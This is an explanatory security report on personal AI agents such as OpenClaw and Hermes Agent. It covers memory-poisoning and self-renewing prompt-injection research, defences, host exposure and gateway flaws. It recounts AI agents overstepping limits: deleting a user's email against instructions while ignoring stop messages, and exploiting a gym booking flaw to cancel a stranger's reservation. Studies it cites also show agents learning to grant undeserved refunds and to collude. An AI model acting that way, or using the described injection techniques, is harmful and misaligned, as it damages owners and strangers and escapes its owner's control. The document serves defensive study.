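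How a harmful rule reaches the agent strongly affects whether it enters memory. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, placed such a rule in the middle of ordinary question-and-answer material and worded it as if the owner had written it. On OpenClaw, the rule entered memory in 99.4% of trials with plain text, 67.2% with PDFs and 54.5% with images. The researchers suggest that plain text goes straight into the task, while PDFs and images pass through a tool, which makes the agent more likely to treat them as untrusted. If so, pasting a stranger's text into the chat is riskier than having the agent open it as a file. In later sessions, which used a simulated mailbox, calendar and other services, the rule caused a leak in an average of 55.5% of OpenClaw trials.

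*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenClaw with Hermes Agent, using GPT-OSS-120B for both. The paper counts an attack as successful once the harmful content enters memory, which happened in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. The stored content then influenced a later session in 17% of the successful cases on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes.

The rates can be multiplied here because the later rate covers only cases in which the agent had stored the content. Multiplying them for each type of attack and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. But the tests used only one model, and for email, Slack and web pages the researchers supplied the text in a block labelled as untrusted, not through the agent's own tools.

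Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to how freely Hermes uses its memory. Hermes saves more of what it reads, its small memory files fill up sooner and need condensing, and it loads those files into the prompt at the start of every session. They say OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model runs a search. That is consistent with how it handles older daily logs, but OpenClaw's file map says MEMORY.md loads in every private session, so this explanation may not hold for all releases.

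An attacker can also exploit the agent's ability to write skills, by getting a harmful step into a task that the agent later saves as a procedure. This worked in 58% of attempts on Hermes, and the saved step influenced 62% of the later sessions that tested it. Dash and colleagues warn that such a skill can get worse over time, because Hermes treats steps that ran without an error as confirmed and builds later revisions around them. They didn't test OpenClaw this way because it couldn't write skills at the time. It now does so by default, so it probably has a similar weakness, though its review process differs and the Hermes rates may not apply.

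### Poison that renews itself

Planted text can disappear by accident when an agent drops old conversation because its context is full, condenses its logs into short notes, or retrieves only the entries that seem relevant to the current task. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) designed the attacks in *Zombie Agents* to survive these losses.

When an agent remembers only recent text, the attacker plants an instruction to revisit the attacker's web page before each action. Every visit puts a fresh copy of the instruction into memory, so it never becomes old enough to drop out. When an agent searches a large store of memories, the attacker surrounds the planted instruction with sentences on many common subjects. A search about flights can then bring up the instruction even if the agent stored it while shopping for shoes.

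In the tests with recent-text memory, the self-renewing instruction persisted through 20 unrelated tasks, while ordinary injections disappeared once the memory filled. In a searchable store of 3,000 entries, the attack left about 240 copies of itself, and around 23 of the top 50 search results were malicious. But before this second test, the agent had completed 300 tasks designed to lead it to the hostile content, which is far more exposure than one bad email. The researchers also tested their own simple web agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, both small and now old models, so these rates don't transfer to OpenClaw or Hermes.

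Condensing the memory helped considerably. The agent carried out the harmful command in about 77% of rounds when it stored the raw text, about 12% when it stored its own reflections, and 3% to 15% when it stored refined lessons. OpenClaw's MEMORY.md is closer to refined lessons than to raw text, which is somewhat reassuring, but condensing isn't a dependable filter. Dash and colleagues found that repeating a claim across several inputs makes it look important when the agent condenses its history. This method got the false claim into memory in 45% of cases on OpenClaw and 85% on Hermes.

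Warnings in the prompt did little to stop the self-renewing attack. Yang and colleagues tested three standard warnings, such as marking outside text and telling the model not to obey it, but the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time. They recommend that memory systems record the source of every entry and keep outside data separate from instructions.

### Labels and checked writes

An entry's provenance is a record of where it came from. OpenClaw's memory files mix the owner's wishes, the agent's own notes and claims from strangers, and the model receives them all with equal authority. Ma and colleagues measured the effect by putting a harmless note in memory that documents should include a short review of risks. The agent added one in 14 of 30 tasks, although the user hadn't asked for it. An explicit instruction from the user reduced this to zero. With a general policy in memory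 against unrequested additions, the agent still added the review in four cases.

Their defence, ZoneClaw, lets the agent remember a claim without letting the claim direct what it does. It divides memory into three zones. A policy zone holds fixed rules, a trusted zone holds facts that the user or a check has confirmed, and an untrusted zone holds claims from outside together with their source. It also divides the agent into four processes:

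- The observer reads outside content and can write only to the untrusted zone. It can't send messages or take other outward actions.
- The gatekeeper compares each claim with the policy and trusted zones, and moves it to the trusted zone only if they support it.
- The planner breaks the owner's request into steps, without access to the untrusted zone.
- The executor carries out those steps, also without access to the untrusted zone.

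If an email claims that all outgoing mail now needs an extra recipient, the observer stores the claim, but the executor never receives it because nothing in the policy or trusted zones supports it.

With ZoneClaw, successful attacks fell from 372 to 6 of 480, and the agent still completed the owner's task in 458 trials. All six failures involved Qwen3.7-Plus and the forum post that pointed to a wrong source. The gatekeeper promoted the harmless facts in all 30 trials and the malicious instruction in none of 30, so it was far more selective than file protection. The comparison favors the gatekeeper a little, because the harmless entries were facts while the malicious one was a new procedure with a destination. A real accountant's new address might also have to wait for the owner's confirmation.

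Labels were not enough without a check. When Ma and colleagues kept the zones but copied every claim into the trusted one, the attacks succeeded in 34 of 60 trials. They also tried two attacks designed against ZoneClaw, one that supplied fake evidence of approval and one that split the harmful rule across two emails. Neither succeeded in any of its 15 trials. In a cost test with Qwen3.7-Plus, the extra processes made a task take about 2.3 times as long and cost about 1.7 times as much.

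ZoneClaw is good evidence that the weakness isn't strictly "inherent to the architecture", at least for memory. It runs on OpenClaw without changing its code and sharply reduces the attacks by changing what each process can see. But the prototype relies on separate prompts and tool permissions to keep its zones apart, and the operating system doesn't enforce them. The tests also leave out malicious skills. A hostile script with access to the agent's files could presumably write to the trusted zone directly.

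An agent can also easily lose track of where a memory came from. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, gives the example of an agent that reads a web page and saves a note about it in its own words. The note then looks like the agent's own memory, although its content came from a stranger. Louck proposes tying an entry's authority to its origin, so that rewriting the entry can't give it more authority. *Ground Truth First* (2026), a study of how to evaluate agent memory, reports that this method reduced attack success to 0%.

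Filtering incoming text is less effective than checking what the agent writes, because many harmful entries contain no command. For example, a document might state that re-entering a Wi-Fi password on a certain website is standard procedure. PromptArmor, the best overall of the four detectors that Dash and colleagues tested, caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information. Adapting it to memory attacks didn't improve it.

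### Undoing the damage

Huang and colleagues found that their prompt-level defence, an instruction to be careful, reduced harmful writes in many settings but gave limited protection once a harmful rule was in memory. Prevention will sometimes fail, and the owner then has to find and remove the entry or restore the files to an earlier state (rollback).

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that rollback depends on what the system records when it stores an entry. If each entry includes its source and version, an owner can remove everything that came from one malicious email. Without those records, the owner may have to restore the whole workspace from a backup and lose whatever the agent has learned since that backup.

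The files are easy to back up because they are mostly plain text, and Wang and colleagues' test program did it automatically. Choosing which backup to restore is harder because state poisoning can go unnoticed for weeks, so the latest backup may already contain the planted entry. OpenClaw's undo button for learned skills can reverse a change to a skill, but it doesn't remove a false entry from MEMORY.md. A hostile page or email that the agent still reads regularly can also poison the restored files again. Restoring a backup can't recall an email the agent has already sent, so the owner still has to replace any passwords or keys that may have leaked.

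## Can the agent become unsafe without an attacker?

An agent can become unsafe even if nobody attacks it. It can learn a bad habit from its own successes, lose an instruction the owner gave it, or pursue a reasonable goal by means the owner would never have approved. The owner then has no hostile email or skill to find and delete.

### Learning the wrong lesson

Suppose an agent answers customers for a small online shop. It gives one customer an undeserved refund, gets a glowing review, and notes that refunds lead to good reviews. The note is accurate, but an agent that follows it will start giving money away. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for cases like this, in which an agent's changes to itself lead to harm that nobody intended.

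The study covered changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows to complete a task). Only the changes to the model involved retraining. The table shows results before and after the changes to memory and workflow.

| What changed | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: strategies from three rounds of fixing software bugs | Refusals of requests for harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
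| The same | Attack success rate for those requests | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Memory: records of past cases and the feedback on them | Actions against the interests of the user or the business | 0% | 71.8% |
| Workflow: 20 rounds of optimisation on coding tasks | Refusals of requests for harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| The same | Attack success rate for those requests | 54.4% | 83.1% |

In the first memory test, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote a summary of what had worked when it fixed bugs. With that summary in its context, it refused far fewer harmful requests. Owners rarely ask their agents for malware, so the result matters to a household mainly if weaker refusals also make prompt injection easier, which this test didn't measure.

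The second memory test is closer to what a personal agent does. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback followed by a new request. In one, a user said they had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing because similar replies had earned good feedback before. None of the seven models acted unsafely without the history. With it, GPT-5 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst. The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the 71.8% measures how readily models follow a misleading record, not how often an agent would build up such a record by itself.

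A longer simulation suggests that an agent can become unsafe without an attacker. A customer service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B served simulated users for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, shortly before this change it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

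The workflow result had a less obvious cause. The optimised workflow generated three answers and combined them, favouring the most detailed one. This is sensible for ordinary programming, but the most detailed answer to a harmful request can also be the most dangerous.

In the tool tests, agents received 25 pairs of tasks. The first task led the agent to write a tool, and the second gave it a chance to reuse the tool where a careless design could do damage. On average across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases. That rate doesn't prove that reuse made matters worse, because models also write insecure code from scratch. But reuse can cause trouble. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to find personal details in customer data and later used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent both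 save procedures for reuse, so they could make the same kind of mistake.

Shao and colleagues also tested models that had retrained themselves on tasks they generated. Safety fell in all of them, and one agent that operated a computer lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. These results don't transfer directly to agents that only rewrite files. An owner can delete a bad note from MEMORY.md, but there is no equivalent way to delete a behavior that a model learned through retraining.

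Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested whether a short run of experience could undo earlier training. They had trained some of the models beforehand, but during the test only the history in the prompt changed. The models could solve maths problems directly or use a coding tool at a higher cost, and hard problems often required the tool. Each model first worked through up to five easy problems that didn't require the tool, then faced hard ones.

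The strongest effect was in Qwen3-4B, a small model trained with rewards for correct answers and for using the tool. After five easy problems, its tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Without this training, the model's accuracy fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%, so the training made it more accurate at first but slightly less accurate after the easy problems. GPT-4.1-mini's tool use fell less, from 58.6% to 47.1%. Skipping a tool isn't harmful in itself, but a personal agent could drift in a similar way if it checked a few invoices, found nothing wrong and stopped checking.

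Han and colleagues also had eight agents play a game in which they could collude for a higher reward if enough of them joined in. When four were enough, training had reduced the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7%, but the rate climbed again over three rounds as the agents saw collusion pay off. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures pushed the rate down, often almost to zero. In a separate bargaining game, a trained model kept to its assigned role fairly well for all six rounds. Han and colleagues conclude that alignment erodes rapidly under self-evolution, but their results suggest that this depends on what the agent's environment rewards.

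Both teams tested research agents, not OpenClaw or Hermes Agent, and their rates don't predict how often a household agent would go wrong. The test agents received a clear score or rating, whereas a personal agent may get only a thank-you or silence. The same mechanism could still affect personal agents, because they also load records of past work into the prompt. Hermes adds to the risk because it confirms steps that ran without an error, and such steps can still be bad ideas.

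### Losing an instruction

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted on X that OpenClaw had started deleting her email even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Fortune (2026) and Krebs on Security (2026) quote the post, and Krebs describes screenshots of her ordering the agent to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

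According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Yue then connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It deleted more than 200 emails.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports Yue's explanation that the main inbox was large enough to trigger context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session nears that limit, the agent software replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. If the summary keeps the task of clearing the inbox but omits the instruction to wait, nothing in the model's input indicates that it needs permission.

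This would explain why the earlier trial went well, since a smaller inbox might never have filled the context. But the explanation comes from Yue, who hadn't fully worked out what happened. She had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her new messages telling it to stop. They may have been waiting in the session's queue behind the task deleting her email, though that is a guess.

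Accounts of the damage differ too. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes only an attempt to delete emails. TechBriefly gives a more specific figure, but it also comes from Yue's own posts.

If compaction was the cause, a rule in AGENTS.md would probably have been safer than one in the chat, because OpenClaw loads that file separately from the conversation. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. Such a promise carries over only if the agent saves it to a file, and the agent could still ignore it, as it could any saved rule.

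### Reaching a goal by unacceptable means

Andrew Bird, an Australian software developer, asked an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to get places in popular gym classes. He described the result in a company blog post, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, which he has reportedly since taken down. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) reported the story on 10 August 2026.

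According to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, the agent first used a flaw in the booking software to book classes months ahead, which the gym didn't allow. Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and asked whether the agent could move him up. It found that the system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the top of the list. It told Bird, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". Bird asked it to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* adds that Bird then had the agent report the flaw to the software provider.

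Most of this rests on Bird's account and the messages he received from the agent. Neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software had responded to requests for comment when Engadget published its article. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* notes that nobody has identified the gym member who lost the place, and that no Australian regulator or police force has publicly called the incident an attack. The article also says the agent took first place for Bird, but according to the message quoted elsewhere, he moved from fourth to third. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the incident to 30 April, but its sources are Bird's post and the ABC report, so it doesn't confirm the story independently.

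A later experiment makes Bird's account more plausible, though it can't confirm what happened at the real gym. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) reports that the security company Aikido built a fake gym website with the two reported flaws and ran OpenClaw with Opus 4.6 on it ten times. The agent got around the booking limit in nine runs, five of them after the first message. In two runs it cancelled another user's reservation, although nobody had told it to exploit a flaw. Aikido used only one version of OpenClaw. It also left the model's extended reasoning off, and thought this probably reduced refusals.

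The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, cites the ABC report as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent meets the stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user meant. In the published accounts, Bird had never told his agent to leave other people's reservations alone, so it had no such rule to forget, and few owners would think to give one. The agent also treated a question about what was possible as permission to act, and ran its "test" on a real person's booking.

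### Why text filters miss these failures, and what helps

A filter for hostile text looks for suspicious instructions in what the agent reads. The note about refunds wouldn't look suspicious, because it is the agent's own accurate record. If Yue's explanation is right, her problem was a missing instruction, which a filter can't flag. Bird made an ordinary request, and the gym's server accepted the cancellation as valid. Ying and colleagues argue that protection has to cover what an agent does as well as what it reads, though their proposed design is still theoretical.

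A limit on an agent's actions works whatever the cause of the mistake. Yue would have kept her email if the agent's account had been able to read and label messages but not delete them, and a cap on refunds would limit the harm from the shop agent's bad habit. Bird's case is harder because he wanted the agent to use the booking system, and cancelling his own place is a normal part of that. The agent would have needed to ask before each cancellation and show whose reservation it would cancel. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when they involve other people or outside services. It also advises people to keep agents to low-risk tasks.

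Reversible operations reduce the damage when a limit is too loose. An agent can move email to a folder for later deletion, which gives the owner time to notice a mistake. Before changing anything in somebody else's system, it should check that it can undo the change. Bird's agent could cancel a stranger's place but could not restore it. The owner also needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the model obeying a chat message, such as using another device to cut off its access to the mailbox.

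Checks after each self-modification are useful against bad lessons, but they wouldn't have helped Yue or Bird, whose agents could fail without rewriting any files. An owner could keep a short list of test requests with known right answers, such as a customer demanding an undeserved refund, and run them on a copy of the agent that has no access to live accounts. Shao and colleagues found the sudden change at round 60 by repeating test questions in much the same way. Since one episode can be enough, a monthly check could come too late. The checks also need to run automatically, because OpenClaw can edit its skills while the owner is away. Shao and colleagues also propose scanning each new tool before the agent saves it and having a second model review the tool before the agent reuses it for something else, but they haven't tested this.

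In a test on the 40 cases with misleading histories, reminding the agent that memories are for reference only and that it must decide for itself reduced unsafe actions from 71.8% to 51.4%. The reminder is simple enough to be worth adding, but agents that had it still made the unsafe choice about half the time.

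## What changes between a home computer and a cloud host?

An intruder who takes over an agent can use the owner's mailbox, messaging apps and other connected accounts, whether the agent runs at home or in the cloud. The choice of host affects what else the intruder finds on the machine, who besides the owner can read the data, and how easily a stranger can reach the gateway.

### What is at stake on a home computer

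An agent on a home computer usually runs under the owner's user account, so it can open the owner's tax returns, photos and letters. An intruder who compromised an OpenClaw agent would gain keys for online services, tokens that open accounts without a password, credentials for other computers, browser sessions and messaging accounts (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The browser sessions matter because a shop or webmail site that already recognises the browser may not ask for the password again. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists logged-in browsers among the conditions that make an attack more serious. An owner can reduce this risk by giving the agent a separate browser profile that isn't signed in to anything important.

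A home router normally blocks unexpected connections from outside, but the agent is already inside the network. It can try to connect to the router's settings page, a security camera or a shared drive, some of which trust any device on the home network. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) describes one agent running on a Synology storage device, a kind of machine many families use for backups. An intruder who broke into that agent might be able to reach any backups stored there.

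The agent also needs its keys while the owner is asleep, so it has to store them where it can read them without the owner's help. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, added a local store for secrets but doesn't encrypt it on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register. Encrypting the whole disk protects the keys if somebody steals a switched-off laptop, but it doesn't protect them from malware that runs while the owner is logged in.

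Infostealers are malware that copies passwords and keys and sends them to criminals. The ClawHavoc campaign installed one through fake skills, and in June Fadilpašić (2026) reported two more infostealers for Macs in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*. But an infostealer can just as easily arrive with a pirated game. It takes the files without involving the agent's model, and the thief can use the stolen keys from another computer until the owner revokes them.

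Other programs on the computer may also be able to control the agent. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, describes a flaw that let local programs skip OpenClaw's authentication and gain the owner's privileges. OpenClaw patched it on 23 April 2026.

### What a rented server changes

A rented server keeps the agent away from the family's files, browser and home network. An intruder who takes over the server gets the connected accounts and whatever the owner has copied there, which may not be much if the server is used for nothing else. An owner who adds an agent to a server that already runs a website or database loses some of this separation. CyberDesserts found database services on thousands of the machines where OpenClaw was exposed.

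On a cloud host, the hosting company could also read the data. It controls the hardware and the software that divides that hardware between customers, so it can technically copy a server's disk or memory. Encryption that the owner sets up inside the server gives limited protection while the agent is running, because the key has to be in memory.

A snapshot backup of a server copies the whole disk, including the agent's keys and transcripts. If the owner later deletes a key from the server, the snapshot still contains it. To make every copy useless, the owner has to revoke the key at the service that issued it.

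Some cloud servers can also request credentials for the owner's cloud account from an internal "metadata" address. An intruder with those credentials might be able to reach the owner's other cloud machines. *Over 220,000 OpenClaw Instances Exposed to the Internet*, a guide from Penligent, which sells security testing, recommends an alert for unexpected requests to the metadata address.

### How a private gateway becomes public

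OpenClaw's gateway by default accepts connections only from its own machine, according to *OpenClaw in the Wild* by Censys, a company that scans the internet. This is enough for an owner sitting at the computer, but the owner of a rented server has to connect from elsewhere. For this, OpenClaw recommends an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that requires a login to the server. Opening the gateway's port to the whole internet is quicker but much less safe.

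Penligent partly blames an overly permissive default, which seems to contradict Censys. They may be describing different installations, since Penligent also warns that owners who run OpenClaw in a container can accidentally publish its port to everyone.

A gateway can also be public even though it appears to be protected. Mynavi News' *数千のOpenClawインスタンスがアクセス可能、設定の確認を* (2026) reports that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found such a problem in OpenClaw, which automatically approved connections from the same machine. Many server owners ran the gateway behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them on. Because the proxy ran on the same machine, the gateway treated every visitor as local and let them in. O'Reilly advised setting a gateway password or configuring which proxies the gateway trusts.

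O'Reilly obtained an Anthropic key, a Telegram token, Slack credentials and conversation histories through unprotected control panels. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks, describes what appears to be the same discovery. In its account, the researcher also used the chat window to make the agent run skills, and gained full administrator rights inside its container. An open control panel therefore lets a stranger instruct the agent as its owner would, without hiding an instruction in an email.

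People do scan the internet for these machines. The monitoring company GreyNoise counted 9,993 addresses probing OpenClaw's usual port on 31 March and classed 3,282 of them as malicious, according to CyberDesserts. Other software can use that port, so not all of the probes were aimed at OpenClaw. A decoy server described by the SANS Internet Storm Center recorded 52 requests containing the name of OpenClaw or another AI service between 10 March and 13 April.

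### How many gateways are exposed?

A scan can count gateways that are reachable (they answer connections from the internet), unauthenticated (they let visitors in without a password or token), or vulnerable (they run software with a known flaw). Most published totals are counts of reachable gateways, but Censys found that most of the panels it saw in January required a token.

SecurityScorecard, which rates organisations' security, ran the scan behind many of the February headlines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports how many exposed instances the scan found, and Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports how many of them would let an attacker run commands on the host. Later figures from Censys appear in Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) and Sabin's Axios article *Companies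 are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Scan and source | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Reachable control panels |
| February | SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine and Techzine | 40,214 | Reachable instances, 12,812 of them judged open to remote commands |
| February | Shodan, in Mynavi News | 4,765 | Reachable instances that this search engine recognised |
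| 31 March | Censys, searched by CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Reachable instances that had answered a recent probe |
| 7 April | Censys, in Help Net Security | 85,478 | Reachable control panels |
| Reported 13 October | Censys, in Sabin | Over 54,000 | Reachable control panels, with no finding on whether an attacker could exploit them |

Wang and colleagues cite HackMag for a figure of more than 220,000 deployed instances, but this too is a count of reachable ones. Penligent traces it to HackMag's reading of SecurityScorecard's live dashboard, where the count had risen from 135,000. The figure doesn't mean that 220,000 gateways lacked a password or had a known flaw, and it isn't a count of all OpenClaw users, because it leaves out every agent that listens only on its own machine. Some later articles obscure the figure's origin, such as Bhardwaj's *220,000+ OpenClaw Instances Are Exposed*, which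 credits it to Penligent although Penligent had only repeated it.

A public "watchboard" of exposed instances independently produced a similar number. ClawKit reported that it had more than 224,000 entries, each with separate notes on whether the gateway required authentication and whether credentials had leaked. *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* (AI Insight Log) later reported a total of 250,586, and *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* (fanweixiao), which also promotes a commercial hosting service, reported 605,904. These totals also count reachable instances.

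Counts from the same database can differ widely. According to Claw Times, which retells a VentureBeat interview, an executive at the security company Cato Networks searched Censys live and found 230,000 instances one week and almost 500,000 the next. CyberDesserts limited its Censys search to machines that had just responded and found 63,070, which is the safer figure to quote.

The trend is uncertain for the same reason. CyberDesserts reports that exposure fell by 53% after February, but this compares SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 with Censys's count of 63,070. Censys's own counts rose until at least early April. Its later count of 54,000 suggests that exposure has fallen since then, if Censys counted the same thing both times.

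TechRadar's *AI agents like OpenClaw could do more harm than good* reports that 63% of SecurityScorecard's instances appeared open to remote commands, but 12,812 of 40,214 instances is only 32%. The 63% probably includes instances with less serious flaws.

Exposure is mainly a problem on rented servers. SiliconANGLE reports that the exposed instances were concentrated at cloud and hosting companies, and CyberDesserts found that about half of the 63,070 it counted were on the Chinese clouds Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Home computers behind a router rarely show up in such scans. The chance that an owner will expose a rented server is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many servers run OpenClaw without being exposed.

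### A flaw that also reached private gateways

A gateway that listens only on its own machine still needs updates, as the flaw CVE-2026-25253 showed. According to Penligent's summary of the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, OpenClaw's control panel accepted a gateway address from a web link, connected to it automatically and sent the owner's access token. An attacker could therefore make a link that sent the token to their own machine.

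According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, an attacker could connect to the owner's gateway, turn off its safety controls and run commands. The attack needed only one click by the owner, and keeping the gateway off the internet didn't prevent it, because the owner's browser made the outgoing connection. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in release 2026.1.29, shortly before its public disclosure on 3 February.

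Several articles confuse this flaw with others. Bhardwaj equates it with "ClawJacked", in which a web page guessed the password of a gateway on the visitor's own computer, but Penligent lists ClawJacked separately, with a fix in release 2026.2.25. A scan by the security company Hunt.io, *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), is also hard to interpret. Penligent says it found over 17,500 instances affected by CVE-2026-25253, but the flaw Penligent describes, which handed out stored keys without a login, doesn't match the database entry.

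Penligent and ThaiCERT together list nine separately catalogued OpenClaw vulnerabilities. Nine is a minimum, because Penligent included only those it considered most important. The gateway's release number is more useful to an owner than this count. ThaiCERT also recommends considering new passwords and keys after an update, because updating can't undo an earlier theft.

### Managed hosting

The owner of a self-managed server has to install updates, close ports and replace keys. Claw Times notes that OpenClaw has no central way to patch many installations, so each administrator has to update their own. A managed host runs the gateway for a fee and can update all its customers' gateways at once. It can also put every gateway behind its own login page, which would prevent most of the accidents that the scans found.

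With a cloud host, the owner has to trust another company with the agent's files and account keys. That company holds the keys to many people's mailboxes, so a single break-in could affect all of them. If the host runs agents in containers, which share the core of one operating system, a flaw in that core could also let one customer reach another's agent. Virtual machines reduce this risk because each has its own operating system.

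Jin and colleagues point out that when several people share an agent, one user can influence what it later does for another. ClawBeat reports that OpenClaw 2.0 introduced shared cloud sessions, in which several people work with one agent that keeps its context. A couple might find this convenient for planning a holiday, but the agent could reveal private information from that context to either of them.

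Hosting companies' claims are weak evidence of how safe their hosting is. ClawMate's *40,000 OpenClaw Instances Found Exposed on the Internet* (2026) describes all these self-hosted instances as "accessible to anyone", although Censys had found that most panels required a token. Before signing up, an owner should find out whether each customer gets a separate virtual machine, which employees can read the files, how quickly the company installs updates, and how long it keeps backups after an account closes.

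### Isolating, wiping and restoring the host

According to Penligent, Microsoft advises people to try OpenClaw only in a dedicated virtual machine or on a separate physical computer, with accounts created for the trial and no sensitive data. A spare Mac mini at home can meet this standard as well as a rented server can, if the owner doesn't sign in to the family's accounts on it. The Mac mini should also be on a guest network, because otherwise it can reach the other devices in the house.

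A dedicated machine is easier to clean up after an attack. The owner can delete a rented server or a virtual machine and create a new one in minutes. Before wiping a family computer, the owner has to save everyone's files, which is a strong reason to put it off.

The latest full snapshot may already contain the malware or a planted memory, so it is safer to install a fresh copy of the agent and transfer only the memory files and skills the owner has read. Penligent recommends first disconnecting the machine from the internet, then replacing every key the agent could read and checking for scheduled jobs the intruder may have added. A sandbox can add a barrier on any of these machines, but according to ClawBeat, the new one in OpenClaw 2.0 is off by default.

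### Does a local agent keep data private?

An agent on a home computer is only partly private if it calls a cloud model. In the plumber's invoice example, the model provider has received the owner's request, the search results, the text of the email and the persistent files by the third model call. Those files may describe the owner's family, health and current projects. Only the mail program and the saved invoice stay on the home computer.

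Files that the agent never opens stay on the computer, which is an advantage over a rented server to which the owner has copied a whole document folder. But the agent also contacts the provider when the owner isn't using it. A heartbeat every 30 minutes triggers up to 48 runs a day, and any run that checks the inbox sends new messages to the provider.

Running the model at home stops this flow, and a privacy router can stop part of it by sending some requests to a local model. Other companies may still receive data. If the owner talks to the agent through Telegram, the conversation passes through Telegram's servers, and a web search sends the search terms to the search engine. An owner who wants a fully private conversation has to run the model locally and use the gateway's own web chat.

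### Do small local models resist prompt injection less well?

Small models that run on home computers may be easier to trick with planted instructions, because they have less capacity to work out which sentences in a long context come from the owner. The 2026 tests on agents don't settle the question. Ma and colleagues' memory attacks succeeded in 75% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 combined, and in 80% with GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus. The difference is small, and neither GLM-5.2 nor Qwen3.7-Plus is small enough to run on an ordinary home computer.

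Dash and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, which an owner can download and run on a powerful machine, but they didn't compare it with a cloud model. Yang and colleagues found that their self-renewing attacks worked on two small models, but they didn't test a large one. A fair test would run the same attacks on the same agent and change only the size of the model.

Size is also unlikely to be the only factor. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much easier to attack than Claude Opus 4.6, though both are large cloud models from the same company. A local model can still forward its owner's tax return if it obeys a hostile email. Until someone directly compares small local models with large cloud models, an owner who switches to a small local model for privacy should assume that it is easier to fool and give it fewer permissions.

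### The layouts compared

"Removed" and "added" in the table are relative to the other layouts.

| Layout | Risks removed | Risks added | Risks unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and model on the home computer | No model provider or hosting company receives the context | Personal files, browser and home network within reach; possibly weaker resistance to injection | Hostile emails and skills; infostealers; data sent through messaging apps |
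| Agent at home, model in the cloud | No hosting company can read the agent's disk | Personal files, browser and home network within reach; the model provider receives the context | Hostile emails and skills; infostealers; flaws in the gateway |
| Agent on a self-managed server, model in the cloud | No direct path to the family computer or home network | A gateway open to the internet by mistake; access by the hosting company; secrets in snapshots | Hostile emails and skills; misuse of connected accounts; context sent to the model provider |
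| Agent on a managed host, model in the cloud | No direct path to the family computer; fewer set-up mistakes by the owner, if the host is competent | Access by the host's staff; one break-in could affect many customers; backups outside the owner's control | Hostile emails and skills; misuse of connected accounts; context sent to the model provider |

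## How do sandboxes and policies limit what the agent can do?

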